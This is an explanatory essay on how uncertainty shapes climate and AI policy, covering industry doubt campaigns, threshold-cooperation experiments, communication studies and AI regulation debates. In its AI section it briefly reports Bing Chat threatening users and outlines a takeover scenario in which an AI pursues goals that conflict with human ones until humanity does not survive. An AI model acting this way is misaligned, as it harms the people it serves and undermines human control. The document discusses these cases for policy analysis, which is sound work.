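ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of choosing documents selectively, and argued that it had not hidden its research because it had published it in journals. Critics also objected that most of the early advertisements came from Mobil, which was separate from Exxon until 1999. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes looked at Exxon, Mobil and the merged company separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

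Exxon published climate research in scientific journals, so "Exxon hid the science" is a poor summary of the evidence. But far more people read the *New York Times* than read journals of atmospheric science, and the public got the more doubtful message. Comparing percentages exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a scientific paper and an advertisement about a treaty have different purposes, but that difference does not explain Raymond's claim that the planet was not warming.

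### Two decisions in two days

On 21 December 2004, a US federal task force recommended that importing prescription drugs from Canada remain illegal, because it "could not be sure" that the drugs would be safe. The next day, the US Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, so it stopped requiring environmental impact statements for its forest plans and dropped a rule that protected species from destruction by logging.

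The sociologist William Freudenburg, in *SCAMming environmental policy*, uses this pair of decisions to show that uncertainty alone does not favour either side. Each agency also needed a default view of what should happen when nobody knew the answer. The task force held off the activity until there was evidence that it was safe, while the Forest Service held off protection until there was evidence of harm.

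Both decisions could be right. The imported drugs might have done great harm for a small saving, and the environmental statements might have cost more than they were worth. But the agencies should have argued from those costs and benefits, because in each case "we can't be sure" was equally true of both options. Freudenburg thinks organised industries have become good at getting the default they want. Both decisions helped established businesses, American drug makers in one case and logging companies in the other, but two examples picked for their contrast can't establish a pattern.

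*Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson, 2008) argues that because most scientific findings are matters of probability, opponents who can stop an agency from regulating until the evidence is unambiguous can defeat or postpone most rules, often for decades. Freudenburg contrasts this with the more familiar worry that industries take control of the agencies that regulate them. An industry can avoid regulation without that control if it can keep the agency waiting for more evidence.

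The three sociologists reviewed controversies that other researchers had already documented and concluded that the tactic was more common than people had realised. Their study, which they call exploratory, can't be used to estimate how often the tactic fails, because campaigns that delay a rule only briefly are rarely documented.

### How honest studies can mislead a policymaker

An industry can create false beliefs without funding dishonest studies. The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner showed this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), using a computer model of scientists, policymakers and a propagandist.

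In the model, an old option works at a known rate. A new option is slightly better, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists test it, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policymakers do no research. They hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to make the new option look worse.

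In an invented example, an old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures either 60% or 40%. The truth is 60%. Each cure in a trial multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The trial's effect on the odds therefore depends only on the number of cures minus the number of failures.

Suppose that in each round a policymaker hears directly from three scientists, who each run one study. The company that sells the old treatment searches through 20 other studies and forwards every one in which failures outnumber cures. The table shows the average results per round.

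| Patients per study | Share of studies with more failures than cures | Cures minus failures, heard directly | Cures minus failures, forwarded by the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | +6 | −9.4 | −3.4 |
| 100 | 1.7% | +60 | −1.6 | +58.4 |

With ten patients per study, about one study in six points the wrong way by chance, so the company has plenty to forward. After three rounds, a policymaker who started out undecided will typically think the new treatment has only a 2% chance of being better, while scientists who see all the results will be almost certain that it is. With 100 patients per study, the company usually finds nothing to forward.

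Weatherall and colleagues likewise found in simulations that selective sharing worked best when studies were small, the propagandist could search many scientists' results, and policymakers heard from few scientists directly. In the invented example, a policymaker who listened to five scientists instead of three would lean slightly toward the correct conclusion.

They also modelled a company that runs its own studies and publishes only those with results that suit it. If its budget covers a fixed number of patients, the company should divide them among many small studies, because small studies give wrong results more often. This costs more than searching other people's work for suitable results, and the studies carry the company's name.

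The policymakers in the model naively treat the forwarded studies as if nobody had selected them. Real officials usually know when studies come from a lobbyist, but to correct for the selection they also need to know how many studies the lobbyist looked through. If a company searched 20 ten-patient studies and found only three with more failures than cures, that count alone favours the new treatment by about 20,000 to 1. An official who sees just the three studies would draw the opposite conclusion. This is a good reason to have public registers of all trials, and reviews that combine every study on a question.

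### When the doubt is real

Oreskes, a historian who helped to make the tobacco and climate campaigns widely known, later argued that industries rarely have to invent uncertainty, despite the phrase "manufactured doubt". According to Lewandowsky and colleagues' summary of her 2015 article, industries exploit the uncertainty that is unavoidable in science. The tobacco companies realised that they could use normal gaps in knowledge to undermine findings that were already secure. Oreskes found the same tactic in a political battle over electricity generation in the early twentieth century, long before the cigarette companies met at the Plaza.

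Her account fits the evidence better. The workers' study described earlier had a small sample but no invented doubt, and the propagandist in the model never lies. If she is right, the practice is also harder to recognise, because fact-checking each statement may turn up nothing false. The deception lies in using uncertainty about one question, such as how much the planet will warm, to cast doubt on another, such as whether people are warming it.

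But if the uncertainty is usually real, the industry is sometimes right about it. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The diet-food industry, which had an obvious financial interest, campaigned against the ban, and Congress blocked it. Scientists later found that saccharin causes the tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in humans, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens.

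A speaker's interest in the outcome therefore doesn't refute their argument. Friedman's case for waiting would be just as strong or weak if an oil company had written it, because anyone can check each step. Interest matters much more when we have to take something on trust, such as whether the studies cited are typical of those that exist. This applies to campaigners too, since they can pick the most alarming studies.

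### The Energy Department's climate review

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who used to run an oilfield services company, had chosen its five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding.

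The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models offer little guidance on how much warming it causes, because their estimates of climate sensitivity range from 1.8 to 5.7°C. They said methods based on observations give a lower and narrower range. They concluded that warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that very aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good.

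These two claims about climate sensitivity have opposite effects. If each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last, wide disagreement around the same average raises expected harm. The reassuring conclusion therefore depends entirely on the lower range. One estimate used in the review, by the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis, is centred on about 2.2°C, while the IPCC's is centred on 3°C. If damage is the square of warming, Lewis's estimate implies roughly half the expected damage. The review's case thus rests more on confidence that warming will be mild than on uncertainty. That confidence is hard to justify, since Sherwood and colleagues also used observations, from more sources, and got a higher range.

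More than 85 scientists responded to the report with a review of over 400 pages, edited by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp. They called it biased, full of errors and unfit for making policy. Zeke Hausfather, whose work the report cited, had published a paper showing that past climate models predicted warming well. He complained that the report left out this result and used a single figure from the paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on models. If he is right, this is close to the selective sharing that Weatherall and colleagues modelled. The five authors had said openly that they were not writing a comprehensive assessment and would concentrate on topics other assessments had played down.

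The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment in September 2025. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that the evidence for it had become stronger, and that much of what had been uncertain in 2009 was now resolved.

### Uncertainty in court

In 2003, the US EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, partly because of doubts about the science. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that the agency could decline to regulate because of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not reach a reasoned judgement about whether these gases contribute to global warming.

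Industry groups and several states challenged the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, but a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld it in 2012. The judges reasoned that the Clean Air Act is a precautionary law, so the EPA did not need rigorous proof of every step from cause to effect, and some uncertainty was not enough to overturn the finding.

These rulings would have made a repeal based on scientific doubt hard to defend. That may be one reason the EPA rested its final repeal, in February 2026, on other grounds.

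The Energy Department's report may still play a part in the case. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Francis Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, quotes a motion that the challengers filed in July. They say the EPA first used a draft of the report to support its claim that vehicle emissions have a small effect, then replaced the draft in the final rule with a new analysis that used undisclosed methods and data. They asked the court to pause the case while the agency redid the work. Menton considers the complaint trivial and suspects the challengers of stalling.

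Seventeen health and environmental groups filed the first challenge on 18 February 2026, six days after the repeal (Martire, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). States and cities followed, and the API asked to join the case in March. In April, the court declined to set a timetable for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026), and the repeal remains in force while the judges consider the case.

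In a separate case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want compensation from ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor for damage from climate change, partly because they say the companies deceived the public. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 about whether federal law blocks such claims and whether the Court can hear the appeal at this stage. If Boulder wins, it will still have to prove in a lower court that the companies misled the public and owe Boulder money.

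## How people and governments respond to uncertain threats

Uncertainty affects behaviour even when nobody is exploiting it. *Uncertainty as Impetus for Climate Mitigation* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and Risbey, 2015) argues that people should see uncertainty as "an impetus, rather than a barrier" to cutting emissions. Experiments can test whether people do see it that way.

### Ten students and a shared loss

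Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts, though nobody told the students that. A student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. (A separate €20 made sure that nobody ended up out of pocket.)

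Ten groups played each version of the game. Before buying chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but could then ignore both. After the students had bought their chips, a computerised spinning wheel chose each uncertain value, with every value in the range equally likely.

| What was uncertain | Loss per student | Chips needed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
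|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | €10 to €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Uncertainty about the threshold halved chip purchases, and 16 of the 20 groups that faced it bought too few chips to have any chance of escaping the loss.

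### Why an unknown threshold undermines cooperation

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and nine students have bought 15 each. The tenth student now decides the outcome. Another 15 chips cost €6, and buying them saves that student €15. They would be worth buying even if the loss were only €10, the lowest value in the range, so uncertainty about the loss hardly matters.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip is likely to be decisive. Once the group has 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 payment. A selfish student would not pay €1 for a benefit of €0.20. But all ten members get the same €0.20, so each €1 chip is worth €2 to the group, which does best by buying all 200.

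If all ten students buy 20 chips, each ends up with €10. A student who buys only the ten cheap chips while the other nine buy 20 can expect €18, because holding back saves €10 and raises the risk of losing €15 by only ten percentage points. If everyone holds back, the group buys only 100 chips and the loss is certain. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma because each person gains by contributing less, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

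The students were less selfish than the theory assumes. When only the threshold is uncertain, the theory predicts that nobody will buy any chips, but 36% of students bought exactly ten, the number available at the lower price, and only 30% bought none.

When the threshold was uncertain, the group had reason to buy 200 chips instead of 150, but the students bought half as many as when it was known. Although the average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, and the average personal pledge from 14.7 to 15.8, 82% of students then bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

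Uncertainty can justify more action by a society even when its members respond to it by doing less. Expected harm includes the harm to everyone, but a self-interested country considers only its own share of the benefit from its emissions cuts.

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity can cause this problem too. Governments control emissions rather than temperature, so even if scientists knew exactly which temperature was dangerous, governments would not know how much they could emit before reaching it.

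In their 2015 article, Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, calling uncertainty "the enemy of cooperation". That claim is too broad, since uncertainty about the loss did not reduce cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Lewandowsky and colleagues also cite a game in which groups cooperated less when the chance of a loss was 50% than when it was 90%. But a 50% chance also means a lower expected loss, which may be why those groups cooperated less.

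### How precisely people need to know the threshold

If the possible thresholds cover a range of w chips, each chip within the range lowers the chance of the loss by 1/w. An expensive chip is then worth its price to a selfish buyer if

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that w can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to their earlier results.

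| Chips needed | Average chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed about where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, no group had any chance, and the best group bought 139 chips, one short of the range.

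Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 still increased purchases by about half. The increase did not help the students avoid the catastrophe, but where damage also rises gradually, as it does with warming, the extra effort would prevent some of that damage.

The cutoff of 15.8 chips depends on the price of the expensive chips. If they had cost less than €0.20 each, self-interest could have kept groups safe even with a range of 100 to 200. Cheaper clean energy could therefore do more for cooperation than better forecasts, especially if, as Barrett told Climate Central, uncertainty about real climate thresholds will never fall to near zero.

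### Early warnings

Real negotiations last for years, and countries can see what others have done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment designed to reflect this, in which 240 people played a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a shared fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

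| What groups knew about the threshold | Average final fund | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The most precise warning seems to have helped, but with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Even after that warning, only two of the ten groups raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player $22.

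Cooperation held up much better here than in Magdeburg. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group that knows only that the threshold is between $0 and $240 does best by raising about $107, because guaranteeing safety would cost its members all their money. The groups raised $101, whereas selfish players would have raised about $11. Most of these groups raised less than $120, but this is poor evidence that cooperation had collapsed, because doing so was close to the best gamble available. In this game, uncertainty also lowered the best amount for the group to raise, from $120 to $107.

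### Wishful reading of wide ranges

Uncertainty can also affect how seriously people take a threat. A forecast that gives only a range leaves readers to guess which values are most likely. *Seeing what you want to see* describes two studies in which people's motives and worldviews influenced that guess. Differences in numerical skill and intelligence did not explain the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

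Such guesses can greatly change how much harm people expect. Suppose scientists say the sea will rise by between 1 and 7 feet, and that damage is the square of the rise. A reader who thinks every value in that range is equally likely should expect 19 units of damage. Another reader might accept the same range but think that 1 foot is the most likely value and that the probability falls steadily to zero at 7 feet. That reader should expect only 11 units.

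Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that wishful thinking is stronger when the range of uncertainty is wider. They suggest that people may therefore find a climate sensitivity range that starts at 1.5°C more reassuring than one that starts at 2°C. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its range from 2°C to 1.5°C in 2013. If they are right, widening the range without changing its mean could make people less worried while raising expected harm.

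### Saying when instead of how much

In *When, not if* (2015), Ballard and Lewandowsky tried to prevent wishful thinking by moving the uncertainty from the outcome to its timing. A standard forecast might be that the world will warm by 1.6 to 2.4°C by 2065. The same projection can be expressed as warming of at least 2°C, arriving some time between 2054 and 2083. They reported that people who read the second kind of statement saw the threat as more serious and were more likely to support action.

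The two original researchers joined a team that failed to reproduce the finding in two experiments (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019, *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?*). In the first, with 513 Americans, the wording had no significant effect on concern about rising temperatures and sea levels, even among the most attentive readers. The second used forecasts about five invented diseases. On a nine-point scale, average concern among 214 people was 5.78 when the timing was uncertain and 5.73 when the outcome was uncertain. The data favoured "no effect" over an effect by about 11 to 1.

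These experiments differed from the original. For example, the first used two climate forecasts instead of four, and the second left out the graphs. But the original was flawed too, because the text that accompanied one version was more than twice as long as the other. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues still consider the wording harmless, so communicators may use it.

Saying "when, not if" is harmless only if the outcome is certain. If warming could plausibly stay below 2°C, perhaps because governments cut emissions, the phrase is false. It would be even more misleading for a hazard that may not exist.

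### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Scientists sometimes play down uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. The psychologist Lauren Howe and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in a study of 1,174 American adults, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Some people read that the sea would probably rise by about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the group that saw both extremes.

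But among people who also read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, the share with high trust was 4.9 points *lower* than among those who read only the best estimate. Both results held across education levels and political parties. This is a problem for the case for urgency, which often depends on dangers that nobody can quantify, because even accurate warnings about those dangers may reduce trust in scientists.

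The wording of uncertainty also matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, using figures on unemployment, migration, global warming and tigers in India. Some people saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. The table shows the combined effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

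| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the figure | Effect on trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore reduced trust in the figure slightly and trust in its source hardly at all. In a further test on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

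In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues also varied the width of the range given for an unemployment figure. Even a fourfold difference had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. If this is also true of forecasts, people may notice that scientists are uncertain but not how uncertain they are, and the argument from convex damage depends on the degree of uncertainty. However, the participants had little context for judging whether a range was wide, and they may respond differently to forecasts of a catastrophe than to unemployment figures.

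Later work mostly agrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics and found that giving a numerical range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, reports mostly neutral or positive effects from admitting this kind of uncertainty, with small losses when it is put into words. It also describes a Canadian study in which people read about a possible health risk from a microorganism in tap water. They trusted the government slightly more when it called the problem a potential risk and recommended precautions.

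Scientists' wording can unintentionally suggest that they disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* found that readers were more likely to think scientists disagreed when one of them described a probability in negative terms (such as "unlikely") rather than positive ones (such as "a small chance").

Most of these experiments measured trust in forecasts, which is different from willingness to pay for emission cuts. Ballard and Lewandowsky's original study did measure support for government action, but later failures to replicate it make it weak evidence.

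### From students to governments

The threshold games can show cause and effect because the groups played under the same rules and differed only in what they knew. The reasoning behind the result also applies to any player, whether a student or a country, that bears the full cost of an effort but gets only part of the benefit.

How strongly governments would react is much harder to judge. The students in Magdeburg played a single real round with money the researchers gave them. They stood to lose about €15 each if the group failed, and they knew the exact range of possible thresholds. A government has far more at stake, answers to voters and industries, and may leave office long before the worst damage occurs. It also faces scientific disagreement about the range itself. Unlike the game's ten equal players, some countries are large enough to keep a substantial share of the benefit from their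 own cuts.

Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the climate talks have looked much like their game. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. This fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, since high costs and pressure from voters could have led to the same result without uncertainty about the threshold.

Unlike the students, governments can change the rules. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country would lose more from those restrictions than it would save by leaving the work to others, it has a reason to join even when nobody knows where the danger begins.

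## The dispute over evidence in AI policy

As in climate policy, some people argue that uncertainty calls for more action on AI and others that it calls for less, but there is much less evidence about AI's risks. Nobody has seen AI cause a global catastrophe, and the companies that build the most capable systems keep much of what they know private. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates these companies, and how it could get that evidence.

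### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models, which cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

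Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause harm of this kind. Newsom vetoed it that September. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both the letter and his veto message, which called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Newsom also objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, when a smaller one might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so his veto was not simply an argument for waiting.

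Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended more transparency, outside assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

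### How much evidence a costly rule needs

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In a 2024 post quoted by Casper and colleagues, he argued that governments should go beyond existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Suppose 2% of people who try to make a certain poison succeed with a search engine, and 2.1% succeed with a chatbot. Banning the chatbot would lower the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

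Casado is right that a rule on AI cannot prevent harm that would happen without AI. The problem is his word "once", which implies waiting for better evidence before regulating. He complained that the discussion of marginal risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals, but a discussion of a system that nobody has built yet could hardly consist of anything else.

Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 other researchers made the narrower claim in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet a high standard of evidence. This fits Pindyck's finding that the prospect of better evidence counts most against spending that cannot be recovered. That prospect is no objection to a rule that costs little and that a government can easily repeal.

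They also set four milestones: a classification of AI risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues find these easy to agree with but too vague to use. For example, the AI Risk Repository, a public database, had already classified AI risks before the article came out, so it is unclear what would count as reaching the first milestone. If nobody can say when a condition has been met, it can delay a rule indefinitely.

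The group's later work is more specific. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, argues that policy should also speed up the production of evidence, for instance by making companies more transparent and protecting outside researchers who test their models. Its co-authors include Bommasani and Li, who both worked on the California report.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction estimates

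Some people call for strong government action because they think AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of this risk. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI extinction risk.

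An estimate can come from similar past cases, as when an insurer uses records of earlier car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. It can also come from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often a huge one will occur. The risk from AI, however, depends on future inventions and political decisions that nobody can model this way. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. The table shows estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, from a forecasting tournament in late 2022.

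| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experts in forecasting | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The figures are also four years old, so they don't reflect how much AI has improved since.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government could not simply trust the forecasters with the best record, because a record is hardly evidence of whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

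That number is so high because their example uses events of every probability, and only one in a hundred is rarer than 1%. A test using only rare events would need far fewer of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening, so if none happened, that would be strong evidence that 1% was too high. The obstacle is again the lack of comparable cases, because nobody can find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI.

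Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the effects are.

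They also give a weaker reason, which is that an unsure forecaster should choose a figure at the high end because some scoring methods penalise forecasters without limit for giving zero probability to something that then happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer under these methods is the forecaster's average estimate, which is also the figure needed to calculate expected harm.

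### Which decisions depend on the estimate

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a rule would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. The rule is worth having if

probability × 0.1 × 1,000 > cost of the rule.

The more expensive a rule is, the more accurate the probability estimate has to be. If the rule costs 1 unit, the probability has to be above 1%. The two medians in the table fall on either side of 1%, so the unreliability of the estimates is a serious problem. If the rule costs 0.01 units, the probability only has to be above 0.01%, and both medians are far higher.

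The tenth in this calculation is also a guess. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which they can't learn from an overall probability of doom. If that is right, a high estimate is not sufficient reason for a particular law.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Another reader asked how they can say that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also suggested that the chosen policies should work well if the risk is high. A policy that is harmless when the risk is negligible can still be far too weak when the risk is large.

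Their most distinctive argument is that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". A government that bans companies from sharing their models openly, for example, should be able to explain why to the people the ban hurts, and a number that forecasters cannot explain is a poor reason. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. He has a point, since reasonable people disagree about most regulation. But a government should still explain its reasons, even if it does not have to convince everyone.

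### The evidence dilemma

The countries that attended a 2023 AI safety summit in the United Kingdom commissioned a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the newest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks appears slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, but acting on too little is also risky.

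This resembles the choice between acting and waiting in climate policy, except that AI researchers study something that keeps changing, while climate scientists had the same planet to study for the 42 years in which they narrowed their estimates. If a careful study takes two years and a company releases a new model every six months, the results will describe a model four generations old.

The report does not say how to resolve the dilemma and, as Inside Privacy notes, makes no specific policy recommendations. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the report describes as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research.

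Bengio goes further when writing for himself in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make an AI system smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. With so much at stake, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what we do. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which is not tiny, and the case for action does not need an infinite loss.

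He also argues that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. If a law takes five years to pass and the danger comes in three, a government that waits for the danger to become obvious will be too late. This is probably his best argument, because it holds even if the chance of a fast arrival is fairly small.

Bengio's claim that decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle" is less convincing. Decision theory supports precautions when they prevent enough harm to justify their downsides, which can include lost lives if AI would have sped up medical research. Bengio accepts that both sides should be weighed, and thinks avoiding a risk to everyone is worth finding a cure for cancer somewhat later. That is a judgement about the size of the risk and the length of the delay.

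Bengio and his opponents also start from different defaults, much like the two American agencies that Freudenburg compared. Bengio expects people who see no danger to prove there is none, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect proof from people who want to restrict others' freedom. Neither side can meet the other's standard with the evidence available.

### Tokson's appeal to the worst case

Tokson, who supported SB 1047, argued two weeks before the veto that policymakers should use maximin when a new technology poses an uncertain but real risk of catastrophe. Under maximin, they would choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

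Taken literally, this argument does not support the bill. In the earlier example, the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose that a safety law would cost 5 units and remove a tenth of the risk. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the law and 1,005 with it, because the catastrophe could still happen. Under maximin, the law is therefore worse than no law, and only a measure that ruled out the catastrophe would be justified. Tokson needs a rule that takes account of a reduced probability, such as the maxmin rule. If the highest plausible probability is 10%, the law lowers the expected loss from 100 to 95, including the cost of the law.

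Tokson also defends the estimates. He would break extinction into steps: people build an extremely capable AI, it pursues goals that conflict with ours, and humanity does not survive the conflict. Each step has some precedent. Computers already outperform people at chess, chatbots have threatened their users, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step and multiply these to get the probability of extinction.

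Breaking the problem into three steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the answer is still imprecise. If the probability of each step could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product of the three could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

He overstates the evidence when he says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The research group AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers about this in several ways, and the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

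### How the evidence can be biased

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, so a government that acts only on proven harms will keep missing certain kinds of harm. They do not object to using evidence.

Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, which would have helped other researchers.

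Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily stop a model from insulting an ethnic group, but the same model may still treat people differently because of their dialect. Standard tests often miss what they are meant to measure. One study of safety tests found that many mostly measured how capable a model was in general.

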